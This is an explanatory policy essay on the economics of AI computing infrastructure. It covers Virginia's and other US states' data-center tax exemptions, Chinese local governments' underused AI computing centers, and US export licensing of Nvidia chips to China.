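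## Tax breaks, promised jobs and lobbying for American data centers

Companies decide how much AI computing to build, but American states compete over where it goes, mostly by exempting data centers from sales tax. Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Its exemption saved data center owners and tenants $1.9 billion in the 2025 budget year, and a fight over whether to end it held up the state's budget for months in 2026. Whether the exemption is worth the cost depends mainly on how much of the construction would have happened without it.

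### What Virginia gives up

Since 2010, Virginia has let large data centers buy servers, cooling equipment and generators without paying the sales tax of at least 5.3 percent. In return, a company must usually invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) sets out these terms in a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which evaluates state programs for Virginia's legislature. The exemption runs until 2035, or as late as 2050 for companies that invest much more. By 2024, only Amazon's cloud business had obtained the longer term.

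| Budget year | Sales tax saved | Companies' investment | New permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.93 billion | more than $24 billion | more than 800 |
| 2024 | $1.29 billion | $32.0 billion | 1,197 |
| 2025 | $1.94 billion | $48.6 billion | 1,610 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which used the companies' own numbers without checking them. The figures include tax that local governments would have received. The commission later gave a lower total of $4.05 billion for the five years to June 2025, which seems to count only the state's share (Scott 2026, in *JLARC*).

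In 2016, officials expected Virginia's tax exemption for data centers to cost $56.6 million in 2021, or less than $7 per resident. By 2025 it cost about $220 per resident. Five companies received 82 percent of the savings, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a policy group that criticizes the exemption. Here again, a few companies benefit while the cost is spread across many people, but $220 per person is large enough for politicians to campaign against.

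### Permanent jobs and construction jobs

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says data centers support 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia. The number comes from the commission's 2024 study, which attributed 59,000 of the jobs to building and equipping new data centers and 15,000 to running them. Both figures include jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their pay. A typical data center of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Construction employs about 1,500 people on site at its peak, but lasts only 12 to 18 months per building.

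Data centers that reported to the state had 9,395 permanent jobs in 2025. That year's $1.94 billion tax exemption cost about $207,000 for each of these jobs, roughly twice the average pay, or about $1.2 million for each new job that year. The Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026) found that urban data centers saved $42.4 million in taxes over about three years and added 53 well-paid jobs, or $800,000 per job. They also supported nearly 300 temporary construction jobs.

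The companies never had to promise many permanent jobs. To keep its exemption until 2040, a company must invest $35 billion in Virginia and create 1,000 jobs. If 68 percent of the money goes to exempt equipment, as it did in the early 2020s, the company saves at least $1.26 billion in tax, or about $1.3 million per promised job. Data centers replace their computers about every five years, so the eventual cost per job would be higher.

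Counting construction jobs makes the exemption look much better. In November 2026 the commission estimated that each $1 million of lost tax produced 29 jobs, as Scott reports, compared with about four for $1 million spent on tanks. The comparison favors data centers because their owners invested about $25 for every $1 of tax they saved in 2025, while the government pays the full price of a tank.

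Most of these jobs last only while companies keep building, which gives construction workers a reason to defend the exemption. In early 2026, members of the electrical workers' union crowded into a legislative meeting room in Richmond to oppose its repeal. One union official said members didn't want to "pack our bags and go travel" for work, according to Mountain Media News' *Workers, Speaker Scott criticize plan to axe data center tax exemption*. The tank suppliers who went to Washington also wanted to protect their work, but they needed one plant to stay open, while Virginia's electricians need companies to keep building new data centers.

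### Would the companies have built anyway?

If a data center would have come without the exemption, the state gives up the tax and gets nothing for it. The commission used to assume that 90 to 100 percent of data center activity depended on the exemption. In November 2026 it lowered this to about 50 percent after a statistical analysis of exemptions across the country, according to Heckt, in *JLARC*. Under the new assumption, the state gets back 22 cents in revenue for each dollar of exemption, down from 48 cents in the 2024 estimate. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) also gives the 22-cent figure.

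Counties also tax the buildings and computers, so state revenue is only part of the return. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County, which has the most data centers, expected $1.3 billion from them in 2026. Heckt puts the figure at $1.2 billion, or 39 percent of the county's budget.

Virginia's tax department estimated that data centers' investments and jobs in 2024 and 2025 would bring in $5.35 billion of state and local tax over five years, at a cost of $3.23 billion in lost sales tax, for a net gain of $2.11 billion. The department assumed that only 10 percent of the construction would have happened without the exemption. In that case, Virginia would have collected 10 percent of both sums, or $0.86 billion. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

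| Share of building that depended on the exemption | Net revenue with it | Revenue without it | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.11 billion | $0.86 billion | +$1.25 billion |
| 75% | $2.11 billion | $2.14 billion | −$0.03 billion |
| 50% | $2.11 billion | $4.29 billion | −$2.18 billion |
| 30% | $2.11 billion | $6.01 billion | −$3.89 billion |

Virginia's tax exemption for data centers pays for itself only if about three-quarters of the construction would not have happened without it. If the share was 50 percent, as the commission now estimates, Virginia and its counties lost about $2.2 billion. The calculation leaves out tax revenue after the fifth year, which might reduce the estimated loss, and local tax breaks, which would increase it.

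Nobody can observe where companies would have built without a tax break, and companies have an obvious reason to say that they would have gone elsewhere. After talking to owners and developers of large data centers, Indiana's development agency concluded that such centers would "likely never" come without an exemption, according to WBAA's *Indiana is offering millions in data center tax breaks* (2026). A report for the State of Georgia used a statistical model and found that only 30 percent of data center construction in the state depended on the exemption, whereas an earlier study had assumed 90 percent. Such models can't include everything that affects where companies build, but they don't rely on the word of the companies that benefit.

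Defenders also dispute that the exemption is a subsidy. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) points out that sales taxes almost always exempt business equipment such as factory machines. Taxing equipment raises the price of what it produces, and customers may then pay sales tax on that higher price. Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, makes the same case for exemptions that are generally available. Virginia's exemption isn't generally available, however. A small firm that buys the same servers for its own office normally pays the tax because it can't invest $150 million or create 50 jobs.

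### Why states bid against each other

States may offer tax exemptions even when they would all be better off if none did. Suppose a company will build one data center in either of two similar states. The data center would owe $60 million in sales tax and bring the host another $100 million in benefits. If neither state offers an exemption, each has an even chance of gaining $160 million, or $80 million on average. If only one offers an exemption, it gets the data center and gains $100 million, while the other gets nothing. If both offer one, each gains $50 million on average. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state does better by offering an exemption whatever the other does, so both offer one and together lose $60 million to the company.

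In this example the bidding changes only who gets the money, since the company builds one data center either way. Exemptions may add a little to the national total by making data centers cheaper. The commission estimated in 2024 that an exemption would initially save $9 million to $15.5 million on a building costing $250 million to $325 million to construct and equip, or about 4 to 5 percent. The largest cloud companies increased their investment by more than 70 percent in one year, and a discount of that size can explain very little of the increase. The tax breaks mainly affect where companies build and who pays, so they are a minor cause of any national overbuilding.

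At least 38 states offered data center incentives by mid-2026. Indiana has granted most of its exemptions for 25 to 50 years, according to *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks* (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026). Amazon received nearly three-quarters of the $825 million in taxes that Indiana gave up between 2019 and mid-2026. State officials could not say whether the state had gained overall from the exemptions.

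Other states are offering smaller tax breaks. Washington's data center exemption cost over $117 million in 2023, about twice the yearly average once forecast for 2015 to 2019, and Microsoft has received more than 65 percent of the savings since 2018 (ProPublica). The state stopped exempting replacement servers in July 2026 (Plautz, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*, 2026). Harpel (2026) lists Ohio, Arizona and Illinois among states that have suspended incentives or declared a moratorium on them. Each withdrawal makes it less risky for the remaining states to withdraw too. In October, Delegate Vivian Watts told a meeting of Virginia legislators, "We have leverage we never had before" (Radio IQ, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting*, 2026).

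### Virginia's budget fight

The Virginia Senate's 2026 budget would have ended the state's tax exemption for data centers on January 1, 2027. Louise Lucas, the Democrat who led the effort, wanted the money to go to struggling families. The House, which Democrats also controlled, wanted to keep the exemption until 2035 with new environmental and energy conditions. Lawmakers were still deadlocked in late April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Deadlocked on Data Center Tax Incentive* (2026).

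Supporters of the exemption could cite the commission's earlier findings, which Cardinal News (2026) used in June to rank it as Virginia's second-best incentive. Some opponents of repeal also argued that the state should honor its agreements, since companies had invested on the understanding that the exemption would last.

On June 22, lawmakers passed a compromise that kept the exemption but taxed the electricity data centers use. WSLS's *Virginia lawmakers pass budget despite data center controversies* (2026) estimated the revenue at about $600 million a year, less than a third of the value of the 2025 exemption. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes the measure as the first statewide tax of its kind. The Data Center Coalition accused lawmakers of breaking their commitments and warned that companies would invest elsewhere.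 Lucas called the deal "a good start", according to Radio IQ's *Legislators, advocates on Virginia’s new data center tax and regulation scheme* (2026).

Governor Abigail Spanberger went further in September with an executive order that barred state agencies from signing secrecy agreements that hide a project's subsidies or its power and water needs. The order also ended some state help with sites and permits for new data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more (Mondaq's *Virginia Launches Data Center Accountability Framework*). Neither measure changed the tax exemption, which was still in force in early December. In November, Lucas cited the commission's 50 percent estimate as a reason to end the exemption, and some legislators have promised to reopen the question in January 2027.

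### The argument that rules would help China

In national politics, the industry and its allies often argue that regulation would let China win. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation also used the argument about China winning that year. The House passed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

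The industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group favors a single national policy over separate state AI laws. Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

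The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has argued that talk of a race with China wins companies public support and shields them from rules. Abiri, a law professor, develops this criticism in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), arguing that giving up regulation to beat China makes sense only if the lead would last, rules slow companies down, and going faster makes the country safer.

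Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping safeguards would soon disappear. But if rivals are that close, a country could lose the lead after even a short delay, and supporters of racing think a few months could be decisive. On the second, Abiri says good rules often help innovation, but much of the research concerns environmental rules and may not apply to AI. The third criticism is more convincing. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, releasing it sooner without safeguards also endangers the country that built it.

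Defenders reply that the rivalry with China is real, and Abiri agrees that AI poses security challenges. Many who make the argument probably believe it, including politicians with no stake in the companies. A company can also sincerely believe an argument that suits it, just as an Air Force officer can believe in bombers. One way to test a company's sincerity is to see whether it accepts rules that burden it but make it harder for China to catch up, such as strict requirements to protect its models against theft.

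Competition with China does little to justify Virginia's tax exemption for data centers, even if it justifies national policies to support them. If a company builds in Ohio instead of Virginia, the United States has just as much computing power.

### Electricity customers and neighbors

Virginia's data centers were paying their full share of electricity costs in 2024, according to the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). But the commission expected them to need so many new power plants and lines that a typical household's monthly bill could rise by $14 to $37 by 2040, not counting inflation. If a utility builds a power plant for data centers that close or never open, its other customers may also have to pay for it.

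Neighbors object to data centers' noise, water use and size. Creigh Deeds, a Virginia state senator, said in October that most voters of both parties wanted at least a moratorium, but added that data centers accounted for more than 90 percent of economic investment in the state. A regional climate group has also called for a pause. By October 2026, more than half of Indiana's counties had restricted data centers, as had Indianapolis. Groups worried about dangerous AI mainly want rules on the models themselves, and gain little when a county turns a data center away.

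Local opposition has made building harder in some places. The commission's chief economic analyst told legislators in November that companies choosing a site had become more concerned about power supply and community acceptance than about the tax exemption. If so, a county's refusal may now matter more to companies than a state's tax break.

Opposition does not yet appear to have slowed building overall. Investment in Virginia rose by half between the 2024 and 2025 budget years, though that was before the worst of the backlash. In April 2026 companies were planning more than 24,000 megawatts of new capacity there, almost four times what was operating in mid-2025. They may never build all of it, and the commission has warned that supplying power for even half the expected growth in demand would be difficult. Opponents have so far won new taxes, more disclosure and local bans, but the largest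 companies have kept raising their national spending.

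## China's local governments and their AI computing centers

American states offer tax breaks to companies that build data centers. Chinese cities and provinces have often gone further and built AI computing centers themselves, through companies they own. By 2025 many of these centers had too few customers, even though China had far less computing power than the United States.

### Why local officials build

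Senior Communist Party officials decide which local leaders to promote, and economic growth has long been one of their criteria. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders with faster-growing economies were more likely to move up. But Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found in 2012 that growth did little for a politician's rank in the party's Central Committee, while connections helped. Still, an official who believes that growth counts has a reason to build computing centers. Construction adds to growth immediately, while a lack of customers may become obvious only after the official has moved to another post.

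Officials also try to match national priorities. In 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a program to concentrate data centers in western regions with cheap electricity. In 2023 the industry ministry, MIIT, issued its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set a national target of more than 300 EFLOPS (300 quintillion calculations a second) by 2025, 35 percent of it for AI, according to 刘 in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*. A new center counts toward such a target even if nobody uses it.

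Local governments control much of what an AI computing center needs, since they allocate land and own companies that can borrow from banks. *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, complained in November 2026 that many localities had grabbed land and resources early as an "entry ticket" and bought chips without considering who would use them (etnet's *【ＡＩ】學習時報：算力供給要避免「一哄而上」* (2026)). Centers that choose Chinese chips over Nvidia's can get lower taxes and cheaper power and water, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026).

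Officials, builders and chip suppliers gain from building the centers. Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, a government research body, warned in April 2024 that many places were building to suit suppliers' sales plans instead of demand (Pan (2024), in *Tech war*). Local state-owned companies and taxpayers bear the losses, often years later. Guizhou, a southwestern province that subsidized data centers heavily, has not made a profit on them, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

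### The wave of construction

In 2023, China had 60 "intelligent computing centers", which are designed for AI (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). By June 2024, more than 250 had been built or were under construction, according to China Telecom's research institute. Developers announced over 500 new data center projects of all kinds between late 2023 and early 2024, though some may not have been built (Sixth Tone, *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*). A much larger official count, at least 7,000 licensed centers by June 2025, also includes centers for ordinary computing.

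Reuters reviewed government purchasing documents and found that state investment in AI computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion yuan, or about $3.4 billion, in 2024 (Malay Mail (2025)). China's four largest internet companies spent about $35 billion on capital expenditure in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Although there were many local centers, they therefore probably accounted for a small part of the spending.

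### What "idle" meant

Reports about idle centers mix up two measures. Rack occupancy is the share of a data center's racks that hold equipment. Chip use is how much of the time, or how hard, the chips in those racks work. In July 2026 the industry ministry announced that rack occupancy had reached 71.4 percent, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* called the same number a "utilization rate". There is no comparable official figure for chip use, so ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* relied on conversations and common estimates.

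| Figure | Date | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2024 | State Information Center, cited by Pan | Use of ordinary processors, not AI chips, in privately held servers |
| 20% to 30% | July 2025 | Four people who spoke to Reuters, in Malay Mail | "Utilization" of local government-backed centers, without a definition |
| 10% to 30% | April 2026 | An assumption by ChinaTalk | Share of all China's AI chips working at a given moment |
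| 71.4% | June 2026 | Industry ministry, in IT之家 | Rack occupancy in computing facilities of all kinds |

Suppose a center fills 70 of its 100 racks, and the chips in those racks work 30 percent of the time. Its rack occupancy is 70 percent and its chip use is 30 percent, and it does 21 percent of the work it could do if it were full and always busy. The high and low figures in the table can therefore both be right.

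The figure of under 5 percent is weak evidence about AI centers. The 20 to 30 percent figure is more relevant, but it is an estimate from people Reuters did not name, and even healthy centers have spare capacity. ChinaTalk, for example, assumes 40 to 70 percent utilization for chips serving AI users. Cancellations are stronger evidence of a glut. Only 11 projects were canceled in 2023, compared with more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025.

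### Why customers stayed away

Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, said in 2024 that the idle government-backed centers tended to be far from the largest cities or too small for mainstream customers. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so ten centers with 1,000 chips each can't easily replace one center with 10,000.

Many of the centers also had the wrong chips. Local projects had tacit orders to prefer Chinese hardware, which came from several makers and was hard to combine into large clusters. A former manager at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, told Pan that Chinese chips worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to use foreign models needed Nvidia's. Jixi, a coal-mining city in the far northeast, nevertheless signed a deal in May 2024 for a 14-billion-yuan data center that would use only Chinese suppliers.

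Poor networks were another complaint. The western program aimed for delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager at a server company told Reuters that many remote centers had missed the target. The state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), later reported that delays among the eight national hubs, and from every province to the hubs, were below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2025 (中国网's *中国发布丨国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026)). Both may be true, since a remote center can have a slow connection to its nearest hub. Such delays matter for financial trading but hardly at all for a chatbot that takes seconds to answer, so distance from engineers and customers was probably a bigger problem than slow networks.

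Investors had expected government bodies and state-owned firms to buy the computing power. Some operators also lacked the skills to run complex AI work, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024). Then DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released a cheap and capable model that others could use freely. When Sixth Tone wrote about the glut, only about a tenth of the 144 companies that registered large language models in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training, which left many centers without the customers they were built for.

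Cheap electricity could not make up for idle computing capacity. Computing centers pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai (Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*). Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, draws an estimated 170 megawatts and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Running all year, the site would save a little under $100 million on electricity compared with one near Beijing or Shanghai. If it lost its value over five years, leaving a tenth of it idle would waste about $130 million a year.

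### Beijing's response

The central government first set limits based on rack occupancy. Its July 2024 plan for greener data centers, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, called for average occupancy of at least 60 percent by the end of 2025 and said that cities below 50 percent should in principle plan no new large data centers. But an operator could meet these rules by installing servers that nobody used.

In 2025 the NDRC went further by starting a nationwide assessment, tightening scrutiny of projects planned after March 20, and banning local governments from taking part in small computing projects. It also wanted new projects to have a minimum level of use and an agreement with a buyer, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Such an agreement is much better evidence that a project is needed than the number of servers installed.

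Officials proposed a national cloud service that would pool spare computing from existing centers and resell it, with standard connections nationwide by 2028. Customers would order an amount of computing without knowing which chips supplied it, which is hard to arrange when the centers use incompatible chips. By the end of 2025 the national platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule work on only 110,000 of the country's 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing, or 7 percent (Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*). An online marketplace had more than 200 suppliers and 10,000 registered business users by September 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*, though registrations don't measure how much computing anyone bought.

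Beijing has kept asking for more capacity. The industry ministry's new five-year plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, more than four times the level of June 2026 (ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*). It favors clusters of 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which should discourage tiny sites. But Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) reports that towns and counties were still competing for data centers in July 2026, sometimes beating major cities. On October 16 Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, and warned against blind competition (The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026)). Officials told both to build faster and to avoid building blindly may well decide that it is safer to meet the target.

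### Demand catches up in 2026

By March 2026, China's AI models were processing more than 140 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, over 1,000 times as many as in early 2024. The price of renting AI chips has risen, and *Világgazdaság*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that oversupply no longer looks like a serious danger.

This has helped some centers much more than others. National rack occupancy passed the 60 percent target, but only seven provinces were above 75 percent. *Study Times* reported that the leading internet companies were running their advanced chips at full load, while local state-backed centers were stuck with cheaper chips that could not keep up with newer models. *The Korea Times* cites SemiAnalysis as saying that older data centers often can't hold modern AI servers and are expensive to convert.

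In 2024, racks more commonly sat empty for lack of customers, but a chip shortage may now be part of the reason. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs found that customers were moving into new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because they could not get enough chips (世界新聞網's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國*).

### Unused centers and too little computing

China could have both unused centers and too little computing because most of the spare capacity was the wrong kind. A laboratory that needs 50,000 advanced chips in one place cannot use a half-empty center in another province.

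SemiAnalysis estimates that China's data centers have 24 gigawatts of electrical capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese AI chips also do only 10 to 30 percent as much computing per watt as imported ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for training AI as China (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*). If China doubled the work it gets from every chip, the United States would still have about 8 times as much.

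Empty racks account for little of the gap between Chinese and American computing centers, as Horinger shows. Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment and Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Horinger's, which explains part of this roughly 14-fold difference. The remaining factor of nearly six comes from Horinger's smaller size.

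Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of Horinger's racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. If Huawei filled the rest with the same chips, the site would rise from 7 to about 9 percent of Colossus 2. Horinger is Huawei's own site, not one of the idle local centers, but this small gain suggests that China's main shortage is of advanced chips, which US export controls restrict and Chinese factories cannot yet make in sufficient numbers. Many local governments built more than was profitable, and China had more buildings than it could fill with the advanced chips it needed to compete with the United States.

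### Can early excess pay off?

Chinese local governments similarly encouraged too many solar factories in the 2000s by offering panel makers cheap land and loans. In 2013 the main subsidiary of Suntech, which had recently been the world's largest panel maker, went bankrupt in Wuxi. Yet panels became roughly 90 percent cheaper over the 2010s, and buyers around the world benefited. TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* similarly compares surplus computing to cheap Chinese electric cars. But an idle computing center produces nothing, while a solar factory that loses money still makes panels and its engineers learn to make the next ones for less.

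Defenders of the centers, including Sixth Tone, compare them to America's fiber-optic cable and to the railways that Britain overbuilt in the 1840s, which later helped its industry grow. Zhengzhou has reportedly given local technology firms vouchers for free computing at a new center. The comparison to cable and railways suits the buildings better than the chips, as it does for American data centers.

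Another defense of China's expansion is that it has already made AI cheaper. Chen Jing, a researcher quoted in Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, credits Chinese models such as DeepSeek with cutting the price of using AI by about 90 percent worldwide. But DeepSeek cut prices by using less computing, which is one reason the local centers lost customers, so the price cut is not evidence that building them was worthwhile.

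A stronger argument is that orders from local centers gave Chinese chip makers income and practice when few private companies wanted their products. If the centers wasted $1 billion on chips, but the experience made all later Chinese chips 5 percent cheaper, the savings would cover the waste once buyers had purchased chips that would otherwise have cost $20 billion. That is plausible because China's four largest internet companies may spend $100 billion on capital investment in 2026, although only part of it goes to Chinese chips and nobody has measured how much the experience lowered prices. The argument is also weaker than it was in 2023. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of advanced memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make, so another order from a local center adds little to production and may take chips from a company that would use them.

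## Selling American AI chips to rivals and allies

Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips partly because the United States restricts their sale. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, wants to sell more of them to China, and the US government has changed its policy on these sales several times. France exports its Rafale fighter to help keep the production line open, but it doesn't offer the aircraft to countries it expects to fight. Chips sold to China, by contrast, can go directly to the companies that American laboratories are racing against.

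### From the first controls to the H20

In 2022 the Biden administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its most powerful chips in China. The stated reason was that the Chinese military might use them, according to a company filing quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. In October 2023 the Commerce Department added a limit on "performance density". Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the banned ones.

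Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits. The banned H100 could be three to nearly seven times as fast. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* still describes the H20 as a huge success in China, because it beat most chips that Chinese factories could make in volume.

On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration required a license for the H20 too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that the administration told Nvidia the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it had placed with suppliers (Nvidia, 2025).

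The administration reversed itself three months later. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licenses. Nvidia told investors it might sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if politics allowed, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia eventually made about $60 million under those licenses. Goel's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* reports that the Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying the chip and that production stopped in late August.

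### The H200 and the 25 percent fee

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, if the government received 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. The bureau, which is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. It now decides case by case, and the seller must certify that

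- exports to China won't delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for one
- total shipments of the chip to China won't exceed half of those to American customers
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export.

The government collects its 25 percent as an import duty, because the chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this roundabout arrangement.

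Beijing was slow to let the chips in. In January it allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). But Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) cited a report that Chinese officials had told some companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. In July a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had shipped "very few". In August China admitted a limited number, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

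Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

### How much computing power the sales add

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the license records for December 2025 through May 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips and the government approved 879,868. The table compares these numbers with Huawei's Horinger data center, which has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100 but has more memory.

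| | Chips | Equivalent in Horinger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 42 |
| Approved in the same months | 880,000 | 11 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 7 |
| Sold in the quarter to October 25, 2026 | about 89,000 | 1 |

The estimate in the last row is Nvidia's $2.4 billion divided by about $27,000 per chip, a price Forkast takes from Reuters. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* also cites Reuters for the number of chips in Hong Kong. Those chips would be worth about $16 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of them as sold.

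The United States approved the sale of 879,000 AI chips to China, more than 30 percent of them for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms, including Tencent and Alibaba, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The total is about 18 times the default allowance, equal to about 49,000 H100s, that a Biden rule of January 2025 would have given most countries. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, which would have given China no allowance.

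Critics sometimes confuse approvals with sales. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That figure is close to the number approved for Nvidia and AMD together, but perhaps ten times what Nvidia sold in its best quarter under the H200 licenses.

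Chinese companies probably got more computing power by renting it. They couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could use them in data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license for chips going to any data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new restrictions could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year. That is about five to six times a year of licensed sales at the October quarter's rate. Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to Congress in December that some American AI chips had been diverted to China.

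### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang argues that a ban protects Chinese chip makers from competition and so helps them improve. If Chinese companies build their models on Nvidia's chips and software, they will need more of both, and Huawei will lose customers it needs to grow. Supporters of this argument add that revenue from these sales pays for American research. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs a financial research firm, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's in an interview quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

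Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that China will develop its own chips whatever the United States does, but that this will take many years and selling chips gives China "a big boost during that time". Both executives have a financial interest, since Nvidia wants the customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that would use the chips.

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose Chinese factories make 1 unit of computing power in the first year, and their output grows by 60 percent a year if the United States sells China no chips. If the United States sells China 1 unit a year, Chinese chip makers lose customers and their output grows by only 40 percent a year.

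| Year | Added that year, no sales | Added that year, with sales | Total so far, no sales | Total so far, with sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 26.3 | 22.3 |

If American chips are sold to China, it has more computing power than it would without them for five years, and less from the sixth. Someone who expects the next few years to decide the AI race should therefore oppose the sales, even if Huang is right about their effect on Huawei. If Chinese output would grow by 60 percent with or without the sales, as Amodei's argument implies, they add to China's total every year.

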